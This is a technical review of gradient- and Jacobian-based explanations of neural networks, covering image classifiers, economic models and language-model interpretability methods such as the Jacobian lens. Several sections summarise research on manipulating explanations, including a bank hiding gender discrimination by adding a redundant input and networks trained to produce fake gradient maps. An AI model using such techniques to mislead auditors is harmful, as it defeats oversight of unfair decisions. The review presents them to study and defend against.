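The derivative does show that changing an input from one value to another has no effect if it is zero along the whole line between them, with the other inputs fixed. The change in the output is the integral of the derivative along that line, so the change is zero too. If the derivative is merely small along the line, the change is at most the derivative's largest size times the distance the input moves. For example, a derivative that never exceeds 0.001 in size can't change the output by more than 0.01 when the input moves by 10.

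If the whole input gradient is zero throughout a connected region, the output is constant there. But a zero derivative with respect to one input doesn't guarantee that the output is independent of that input, even in a connected region. For example, take a U-shaped region with a left arm where x₁ is below 1, a right arm where x₁ is above 2, and a base that joins them where x₂ is below 0. Let the function equal x₂² in the right arm and 0 everywhere else. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is zero throughout the region, but at x₂ = 1 the output is 0 in the left arm and 1 in the right. For this guarantee, the region also has to contain the line segment between any two of its points that differ only in that input, as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input does.

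In a ReLU network, an analyst can check the derivative exactly along the whole line between two inputs. If the same hidden units are on at both ends, the derivative is constant along the line, so if it is zero at one end, it is zero everywhere between them. If different units are on, the analyst can divide the line at the points where units switch and check each part. In the saturated example, the line from 2 to 0 has one switching point, at x = 1, and the derivative below it is 1.

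## Why a large derivative does not show a real pattern or a cause

If the derivative of a network's output with respect to an input is 5 at some point, the output responds to that input there. Even an exact derivative from a network that predicts well does not show that the training data contained this relation, or that changing the input in the real world would change the outcome, though analysts often draw both conclusions.

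### Two inputs that are always equal

When two inputs are identical, as in the earlier example, functions with different gradients can fit the same data perfectly, and those gradients can be extreme. If the target is the common value of x₁ and x₂, the functions 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ both fit, with input gradients of (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99). An analyst who had the second function would report two very large, opposite effects.

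If both inputs rise by 1, the output of both functions rises by 1, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 100 − 99 = 1. The data vary in this direction, so they determine the derivative along it. If x₁ rises by 1 while x₂ falls by 1, the first function doesn't change and the second rises by 199. No two examples differ in this way, so the data don't determine the derivative in that direction.

The training method then determines the individual weights. Because the inputs are equal, the loss has the same derivative with respect to both weights. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. A linear model whose weights start at (0.3, −0.2) ends at (0.75, 0.25), and the gap of 0.5 comes entirely from the random start. The same is true of the two weights that lead into each hidden unit of a network. A penalty on squared weights would make the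 weights nearly equal by the end of training, but this would be a result of the penalty and not the data.

Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but close copies cause nearly the same problem. If x₁ and x₂ each have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by about 0.001, and the target includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, then a linear regression on 10,000 examples estimates the sum of their weights with a standard error of about 0.01, but each weight with a standard error of about 10.

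### Data that lie on a surface

Duplicated inputs are the simplest case of data that fill only part of the input space. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (coded 1 or −1) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the applicant's taxes, which are always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look negligible.

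The same trick works when the data lie on a curve. Suppose every data point lies on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. Adding 10(x₁² + x₂² − 1) to a network's output doesn't change the output on the circle, but it adds (12, 16) to the input gradient at the point (0.6, 0.8). This added vector is perpendicular to the circle, so the derivative along the circle, in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), changes by −0.8 × 12 + 0.6 × 16 = 0.

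Anders and colleagues prove this more generally. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, then for any network and any target pattern of gradients, some function has the same outputs as the network on the surface and gradients close to the target. When both sets of gradients are rescaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in size, the mean squared difference between them is at most d/D. If colour pictures with 150,528 inputs could vary in only 1,000 independent ways, this limit would be about 0.007.

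The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that a network of a given design can represent it, and real pictures lie only near a surface, not exactly on it. Anders and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained image classifiers on digits, clothing and small photographs, then trained a second network to copy each classifier's scores while its own gradients formed the number 42. On new pictures, the gradient maps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The second network also produced the false pattern in gradient-times-input and integrated gradients.

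These are deliberate manipulations, so they don't show how far ordinary training distorts gradients. But the part of the gradient that points off the surface is just as undetermined in a network that hasn't been manipulated. Anders and colleagues suggest that this part is mostly noise left over from training, and they found that maps became less noisy after they removed it.

### Keeping only the directions in the data

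The proposed remedy is to project the gradient onto the surface, discarding the part perpendicular to it. For the duplicated inputs, the projection turns both (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) into (0.5, 0.5). For the bank, it turns both the original and altered gradients into (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), which makes the discrimination visible again.

The analyst has to estimate the surface first. Anders and colleagues fitted a flat piece through each point's nearest neighbours or, where the data were too sparse, used a second network trained to compress and rebuild the pictures. For the small photographs, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. An attacker who knows about the projection can try to manipulate the projected gradient too, though Anders and colleagues found this much harder.

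Projection also splits the effect between related inputs differently depending on their units. If the bank recorded taxes in cents and income in dollars, projection would assign nearly all of the financial effect to taxes. The combined effect is more reliable. When income rises by 1 and taxes rise with it by 0.4, the score rises by 0.1 in both the original model and the altered one (400.1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 0.1). An analyst with a few closely related inputs can report this combined derivative without estimating a surface.

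Explanation methods that don't use gradients can be ambiguous in the same way. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compared classifiers built on different measures of distance between cases, using an explanation method that changes the inputs by finite amounts. Classifiers that performed similarly could have different explanations.

### Almost identical pictures with different gradients

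In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the picture and kept the network fixed. For example, they searched for a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog that would give it the gradient map of a cat photograph while keeping the network's outputs the same. They repeated this with 100 random pictures for each of six explanation methods, using a standard image classifier. The maps closely matched their targets, and the predicted class never changed.

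The switching point in the hand-worked network shows how this can happen. Between (1.66, 1) and (1.67, 1), the output changes by only 0.005, but the derivative with respect to x₁ jumps from +1 to −0.5. A picture classifier has many such switching points close to every picture, so a search can find a change to the picture that crosses the ones needed to alter the derivatives.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect by curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so its direction can change quickly only where this surface bends sharply. They prove that, in networks with SoftPlus activations of sharpness β, the gradient changes by at most a constant times β times the distance travelled along the surface. Replacing the ReLUs with SoftPlus at a β of about 1 largely restored the original maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies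 of the picture, worked about as well but took 10 to 50 times as many passes.

The gradient at a single picture is weak evidence that a network has learned a pattern about dogs, because such a pattern should persist when the picture changes too little to see, and the gradient may not. Smoothing the gradient helps with this problem, but not when someone has altered the network. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained to concentrate their gradients in the top left corner of every picture, with no loss of accuracy. SmoothGrad's maps for these networks were also meaningless.

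### Adding the same function to every score

A classifier with softmax outputs has another source of arbitrary gradients, which exists even where the data fill the whole input space. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that we can add any function g(x) to all the scores at once. Softmax then multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels:

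e^(sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ + g) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The probabilities and the training loss don't change at any input, but each score's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Take two classes, A and B, with scores of x₁ and 0, and add 100x₂ to both. At x₁ = 0, the derivatives with respect to (x₁, x₂) are:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | (1, 0) | (1, 100) |
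| Score of A minus score of B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Probability of A | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| Logarithm of the probability of A | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

After the change, x₂ looks a hundred times as important as x₁ in the score of A, although it has no effect on any prediction. The change does not affect the derivatives of probabilities, log-probabilities or differences between scores, such as the log-odds of a two-class model. It does not affect the elasticities of choice probabilities either. All of these quantities still have the earlier problem of directions missing from the data.

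Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, changed a trained image classifier by adding the same term to every class score. The term was ten times the total activity in the top left corner of a late layer. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the regions of a picture that raise a class score, then marked the top left corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. When they applied Grad-CAM to the probabilities, the added term didn't change its maps. They showed only a few pictures, but the result for the probabilities is guaranteed because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Further training wouldn't remove the term, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

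Score gradients often look sensible in ordinary networks, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical a picture is of its class, so its gradient partly describes what such pictures look like. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs with penalties that made the scores resemble such a measure more or less closely. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced those with the picture's average colour, and recorded how well an ordinary network still classified the result.

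Gradients from the networks with the strengthened resemblance identified irrelevant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients. A map can therefore look convincing, and even pass a test of this kind, because it reflects the pictures rather than the network that made the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation.

### Testing whether large gradients mark the useful pixels

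Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most gradient maps, that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their test has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each picture by the size of their derivatives.
2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, say 10 per cent of them, and another that keeps only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. Set all the other pixels to zero.
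3. Train a new network on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy on new pictures from the first one's.

If the assumption holds, the difference is positive. A random ranking gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues applied the test to ordinary networks and to robust ones, which were trained on pictures with small changes designed to cause errors.

| Pictures | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
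|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Positive | More strongly positive |
| Clothing | Mostly no better than a random ranking | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Negative when keeping less than 40% of pixels | Positive |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet-10) | Negative when keeping less than 40% of pixels | Positive |

So for ordinary networks on photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. But the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The positions of the blanked pixels could also reveal the class, because the ranking depends on the original network's prediction.

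### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues therefore built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each picture identified its class. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines, the same for both classes. The digit is in the top block in half of the pictures and the bottom block in the rest.

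Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99 per cent of new pictures correctly, and blanking the block of lines changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks had large gradients in both blocks, while the robust networks had them only on the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were large in places where the digit appears in other pictures, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the pictures with the digit always at the top. The ordinary networks' gradients were then large only on the digit. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they had changed only the digit's position.

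They also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified setting with an infinitely wide network. The simplest version of this setting has ten inputs. In each example, one of the first five inputs equals the class label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every example correctly, but its derivatives are 1 for the first five inputs and 0 for the rest, whichever input holds the signal. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training produced the same gradient pattern, while robust training produced gradients that highlighted only the input with the signal.

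The derivatives of 1 are correct, because raising any of the five inputs would raise the sum, but they don't show which inputs produced this particular prediction. Gradient-times-input picks out the right input here because the other four are zero. It wouldn't reliably do so in BlockMNIST, where the lines have non-zero pixels.

Later work found leakage with integrated gradients too. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) re-examined BlockMNIST with that method, because saturation can make plain gradients unreliable, and defined a numerical measure of leakage. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports substantial leakage in an accurate network and reduces the leakage by editing the network. It treats leakage as a sign that the network relies on the block of lines. The blanking test by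 Shah and colleagues contradicts that reading, at least for the networks they tested.

### Randomisation tests

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those from the original network.

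Plain gradients passed both tests because they changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because it produced almost the same maps from random weights as from trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network.

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients had mixed results when layers were given random weights. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after several layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When pixels were ranked by signed score instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remains because it comes from the input, which is a factor in the product that both methods compute.

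An elasticity also multiplies the derivative by the input's value. If one input is a hundred times as large as another and their derivatives are random numbers of similar size, the larger input's elasticity will be about a hundred times as large. An analyst who finds that long distances have large elasticities should therefore calculate the elasticities of an untrained network on the same data and check that the trained network's elasticities differ.

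The tests are easy for plain gradients to pass, because plain gradients are the exact slopes of the function and normally change when it does. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the results depend on the data. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. The tests therefore don't give a general reason to prefer one method over the other.

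Researchers still use the layer-by-layer test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the weights were randomized, and inferred that the maps show "what the model sees". The change shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

The shuffled labels are more useful for judging whether a pattern is real. A network that has memorised them must respond to differences between pictures, so it has non-zero derivatives somewhere, even though the labels are unrelated to what the pictures show. Its accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing, which revealed that it had learned no real pattern. For a network that predicts moderately well, an analyst can shuffle the outcomes, retrain several times and record each input's average derivative. If an input's average derivative in the network trained on the real outcomes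 is no larger than in the shuffled runs, chance could explain it.

### Does the impossibility theorem cover plain gradients?

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. An analyst sees the scores for one case and has to decide between two descriptions of the network near that case, such as "the output rises with this input" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the networks that fit each description. The theorem states that

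specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A biased coin does equally well. If it chooses "falls" with probability 0.3, its sensitivity is 0.3 and its specificity is 0.7.

The theorem covers only the methods described in the previous section, whose scores add up to the change in output (completeness) and treat each input of an additive function separately (linearity). It also requires that the baseline include values outside the range of changes the analyst is asking about, and that the set of possible networks be flexible enough to allow any given behaviour near the case and to vary freely elsewhere. The proof uses this flexibility to change the score by altering the function far from the case, while leaving its behaviour nearby unchanged.

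Plain gradients are linear in this sense but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the hand-worked network at (2, 1), for example, the derivatives add up to 2, but the output rises by 2.5 from the baseline (0, 0). Bilodeau and colleagues also state that gradients succeed for small enough changes. This is true for any one network whose derivative exists at the point. But if the size of the change is fixed in advance for a whole class of networks, the guarantee also requires a limit on how quickly slopes can change. Without that limit, a network could be flat at the input and rise steeply just inside the fixed distance, so plain gradients can fail as badly as the methods in the theorem.

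*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem depends on complicated functions. It proves that one score per input can also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. This supports reporting one combined effect for income and taxes instead of two separate ones. Both results concern how well scores describe a network, and even perfect scores wouldn't establish what caused the outcomes in the data.

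### A real pattern that is not a cause

Suppose a hotel charges more on nights when demand is high. Let u be the level of demand and v a part of the price that has nothing to do with demand, both independent and standard normal:

- price = 100 + 20u + 10v
- rooms sold = 200 − price + 60u

At any given level of demand, raising the price by 1 loses one sale. But the best prediction of sales from the price alone has a slope of

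−1 + 60 × 20/(20² + 10²) = 1.4

At a price of 100, where expected sales are also 100, the network's elasticity would be +1.4, but the true effect of changing the price is an elasticity of −1. A manager who trusted the network and raised the price to 110 would expect to sell 14 more rooms but would sell 10 fewer.

The derivative of 1.4 reflects a real pattern, not noise from too little data. The pattern would hold on new nights as long as the hotel kept setting prices in the same way, and the derivative wouldn't vary between trainings on a large enough data set. But the derivative with respect to price includes part of the effect of demand, which is a confounder, a common cause of the input and the outcome.

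If the hotel ran an experiment and set each night's price at random, price would be unrelated to demand, so the second term in the formula would be zero and the slope would be −1. Surveys have the same advantage when researchers set the times and costs of hypothetical trips independently of the travellers' tastes, although people may choose differently on real trips. In location records such as those from Montréal, people who like walking may have chosen to live near their work, so the derivative with respect to distance may include their preferences as well as the effect of distance.

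Without an experiment, the analyst needs a causal assumption, usually that the other inputs include every common cause of price and sales. A network that receives both u and the price can learn the second equation, whose derivative with respect to price is −1. Predictive accuracy cannot confirm the assumption, because the network with the wrong slope also predicts as well as its input allows.

Even if the confounder is measured, the data can't identify the effect of price when price never varies independently of it. Suppose the hotel's price were exactly 100 + 20u. The functions 200 − price + 60u and 2 × price − 100 would then agree on every night, although their price derivatives are −1 and +2. Duplicated inputs cause the same problem. Only a night with an unusual price for its level of demand could distinguish the two functions.

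### When one input causes another

A partial derivative holds all other inputs fixed, which may be impossible in the real world. Suppose a bank's risk score is 0.2 × expenses + 0.5 × shortfall, where the shortfall is expenses minus income. The derivative with respect to expenses is 0.2. But an extra unit of expenses also adds a unit to the shortfall, so the score rises by 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) build such dependencies into the explanation. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each input from its causes and background factors. In their loan example, high expenses without a high income lead to negative cash flow, and negative cash flow without a guarantor leads to an unsecured loan. To change an input, they replace its equation with a fixed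 value and recalculate everything that depends on it. They then search for the smallest sets of inputs that would alter the network's prediction if changed, holding some other inputs at their actual values if necessary.

Strobel and colleagues applied the method to a network for the US food-assistance programme SNAP. Ignoring the dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9 per cent of these causes were spurious according to the causal model. That figure depends on the causal model being right, which they assume. The method also handles only yes/no inputs.

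It finds causes of the model's prediction. In the loan example, a change in income could move an applicant from high to low predicted risk without changing whether that person repays. To learn whether income affects repayment, the bank would need an experiment or a causal model that includes repayment.

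## Jacobians of language models

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It replaces each token with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned for that token during training. In Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 numbers. Everything after this step is continuous, so software can differentiate the prediction with respect to the embeddings as it would for travel times or pixels.

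Elasticities make little sense for token embeddings. The numbers in an embedding have no unit, and an embedding of zeros doesn't mean the absence of a word in the way that a fare of zero means a free trip. Raising one of the numbers by 1 per cent isn't 1 per cent more of anything. Very small changes also produce embeddings that match no token, just as they produce impossible values for yes/no inputs. Researchers therefore use the Jacobian itself and often combine all the derivatives for a token into one figure.

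Most language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer has a list of numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state starts as the embedding, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state, and a matrix W, called the unembedding, turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

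### Which words in the prompt affect the prediction

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, differentiate the final hidden state y, at the last position in the prompt, with respect to the embedding xₜ of each token. The full Jacobian Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ would take one backward pass for each number in y. They instead choose a direction v and run a single backward pass from v·y, which gives vᵀJₜ for every token in the prompt at once. A token's influence is the length of this vector:

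influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

This is the largest rate at which a very small change in the token's embedding can move y along v. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered anything. The method has three variants, which differ only in v:

- Semantic Scope uses the row of W that belongs to one possible next token, so v·y is that token's score.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y most changes the whole set of probabilities.
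- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, so it measures changes in the length of y. A longer y multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which makes the prediction more confident.

In one example, Semantic Scope traced a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". But Semantic Scope differentiates a score, so it has the weakness described in the previous section. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes every influence without changing any of the probabilities.

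Fisher Scope avoids this weakness. It measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. At the actual input the divergence is at its minimum, so its first derivative is zero for every token, and the method uses the second-order term instead:

divergence ≈ ½ δᵀ(JₜᵀFJₜ)δ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here δ is the change in the embedding and p is the vector of probabilities. The network's second derivatives drop out because they are multiplied by a first derivative that equals zero. Fisher Scope keeps only the leading eigenvector of F. If the vocabulary had two tokens, with rows w₁ and w₂, F would be p₁p₂(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ. Its leading eigenvector would point along w₁ − w₂, and Fisher Scope would rank the words of the prompt by the gradient of the log-odds.

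Temperature Scope is meant mainly for sequences of numbers. When a Llama model continued a chaotic series, the most influential stretches resembled the latest values. However, y comes after the normalisation step, which fixes its length except for a learned multiplier on each of its components. If these multipliers were all equal, the length of y would be constant, so every influence would be zero.

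Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the 5, 10 and 20 per cent most influential tokens with zeros and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models, with 1,000 English passages and 1,000 German-to-English translations. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best Scope significantly outperformed the better of gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other, scoring −1.34 against −1.20 (more negative is better).

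Most of the gains were small. For Llama 3.2 1B on the English passages, the scores were −1.32 for the best Scopes, −1.28 for gradient-times-input and −0.26 for a random ranking. The comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it compares the best of three Scopes with the best of two alternatives on the same passages. With a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations, though the methods hardly differed for Gemma-3 1B.

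Integrated gradients has a particular problem with text because its path starts from zero embeddings, which are unlike any text the model has seen. Near the start, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning. In the "Columbia" example, this obscured the influence of the word that mattered.

### A matrix that reproduces the output

Multiplying a network's input gradient by its input doesn't usually give the network's output. ReLU networks without biases are an exception, for the same reason that their elasticities add up to one. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) obtains a similar result for language models by changing the backward pass.

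Many operations in a transformer have the form A(x) × x, where a factor that depends on the input multiplies the input itself. Golden runs the model normally, then treats three kinds of factor as constants during the backward pass:

- gates, such as the sigmoid in x × sigmoid(x)
- the softmax weights in attention
- the divisor in each normalisation step.

With these factors frozen, the calculation is linear in the embeddings. The software returns one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each token, and in models whose layers have no biases the final hidden state is exactly

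y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + …

For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ with less precise arithmetic, as expected if the errors come only from rounding. The match confirms that the code froze the right factors, but it isn't evidence that the model is nearly linear, because the equation holds algebraically for any weights.

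The frozen Jacobian does not measure the model's sensitivity to its input. For x × sigmoid(x), the frozen slope is sigmoid(x), but the true derivative is sigmoid(x) + x × sigmoid(x) × (1 − sigmoid(x)). The second term appears because the gate, sigmoid(x), also changes with x.

| | x = 2 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Frozen slope | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Frozen slope × x | 1.762 | −0.238 |
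| True derivative | 1.091 | −0.091 |
| Change predicted by the frozen slope when x rises by 0.1 | +0.088 | +0.012 |
| Actual change when x rises by 0.1 | +0.109 | −0.009 |

At x = −2, the frozen slope reproduces the output perfectly but has the wrong sign as a sensitivity.

The frozen Jacobian also depends on which factor the analyst freezes. Take the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 6. Freezing x₁ gives slopes of (0, 2), which assign the whole output to x₂, while freezing x₂ gives (3, 0), which assign it all to x₁. Either set of slopes reproduces the output when multiplied by the inputs and summed, but the true gradient, (3, 2), gives 12. Llama's gated layers also multiply two functions of the input. Golden freezes the gate, which is only one of the possible choices.

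Golden used the matrices to describe single predictions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the main input directions corresponded to words in the prompt. In a pilot, Golden applied a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" partway through the network while it processed other prompts. The network then continued a sentence about visiting New York with a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

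Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic representations. But the pilot has only three examples, and a matrix dominated by one direction pushes almost any input towards the same output, so it reveals little about how the model responds to changes in its prompt. Golden acknowledges that each matrix is valid only at its exact input, but argues that this matters less for text because real inputs are always token embeddings. However, replacing one word with another jumps between separate embeddings, and the matrix for the original sentence doesn't predict the result.

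### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a Jacobian that starts in the middle of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, differentiate the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state h at an intermediate layer ℓ, then average:

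J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. It therefore includes the effect of a hidden state on words the model produces later. As *Anthropic's J-Lens: a research engineer's analysis* explains, each prompt takes one backward pass for each number in the final hidden state, and the same passes give the matrices for every layer.

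| Method | Derivative of | With respect to | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Scopes | Final hidden state at the last position, along one direction | Embedding of each token | One |
| Frozen Jacobian | The same hidden state, with some factors held constant | Embedding of each token | One |
| Jacobian lens | Final hidden states at the same and later positions | Hidden state at an intermediate layer | Average over many |

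To read a hidden state, the lens skips all the remaining layers and uses the matrix in their place:

lens(h) = softmax(W × normalise(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly at intermediate layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the hidden state, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix.

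The lens is a form of gradient-times-input with an averaged gradient, so it too depends on where zero is set, and it omits any constant part of the relation. A ranking from the lens is therefore a hypothesis about what the model is computing. The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing the hidden states.

### What happens when researchers change the hidden state

Each token has a lens direction, its row of W × J_ℓ. The main test swaps a hidden state's components along two tokens' lens directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

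On 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate fact, swapping that fact for a random alternative produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test applied the same swap to different questions about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of a country. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as with number words.

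Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap works only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". They also swapped the answers directly, and found that swaps of the intermediate fact took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network. This suggests that the model uses the fact before it has computed the answer.

The researchers also estimated the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each estimate into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the lens part at its original value, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent of trials. This is much better evidence than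 the readouts, because it compares the effects of two changes to the same hidden states.

A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the task. For eight prose passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the readouts about equally often across four tasks. When the model was asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still wrote in Spanish after the same swap when asked to continue the passage. An analyst could not have distinguished these cases using the readouts alone.

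Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position had similarly selective effects. The strongest version reduced accuracy almost to zero on the questions with an intermediate step but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

### What the average keeps and loses

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) applies the earlier result about mean gradients to the lens and concludes that J_ℓ approximates the best linear predictor of the final hidden state if the hidden states are close to normally distributed.

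Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from normal, since a few of their values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They explain the lens by which responses survive averaging. Suppose that a small push to a hidden state changes the score of some later word by the following amounts:

| | One token later | Two tokens later | Average |
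|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second prompt | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The four responses have an average absolute value of 2.5. Averaging over positions gives 3 and −1, whose average absolute value is 2, or 80 per cent of 2.5. Averaging these two numbers over prompts gives 1, which is half of 2. The lens value is therefore 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, although the individual responses range from −3 to 4 and their standard deviation is about 2.5.

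Ostrow and colleagues call the three factors magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence, and define them in the same way for responses with many dimensions. The lens gives more weight to directions whose effects are large, persist over later positions and are similar in different contexts. It misses effects that reverse with the context. For example, an instruction such as "today is opposite day" could change the meaning of everything after it, but averaging over prompts with and without the instruction would hide this change.

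Gurnee and colleagues use an average to separate a model's general tendency to say a word from the word's role in one prompt. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study models' uncertainty, gives the same reason. Averaging is sensible for finding concepts that a model could put into words, but a weak signal in the lens can then come either from a hidden state that matters little or from one whose effect depends strongly on the context.

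Ostrow and colleagues tested the second possibility with sequences in which a separate token, the key, determined whether a visible state should be read normally or reversed. When the key reversed the state half of the time, the exact solution had an average derivative of zero with respect to the state, even though its predictions depended on it. In small transformers trained on the task, the states ranked in the predicted order, with this one last. Its context coherence was still well above zero, so the lens partly detected it.

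They also measured the variation in four open language models. The singular values of the mean Jacobian, which describe how strongly it stretches different directions, differed visibly from those of the Jacobians for individual contexts, so the mean is not a typical Jacobian. In all four models, the leading lens directions had higher magnitude and coherence than random ones, and all three measures were lower for directions further down the ranking. They tested each model on one data set, at one layer and over one range of later positions.

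Context coherence is a fraction. A spread in the units of the response would be easier to use, and an analyst can calculate one by applying each Jacobian to the direction of interest and taking the standard deviation of the results. *U-Space* notes that the published code suggests about 100 prompts for fitting a lens, which would also be a reasonable sample for this calculation.

### Replications and criticism

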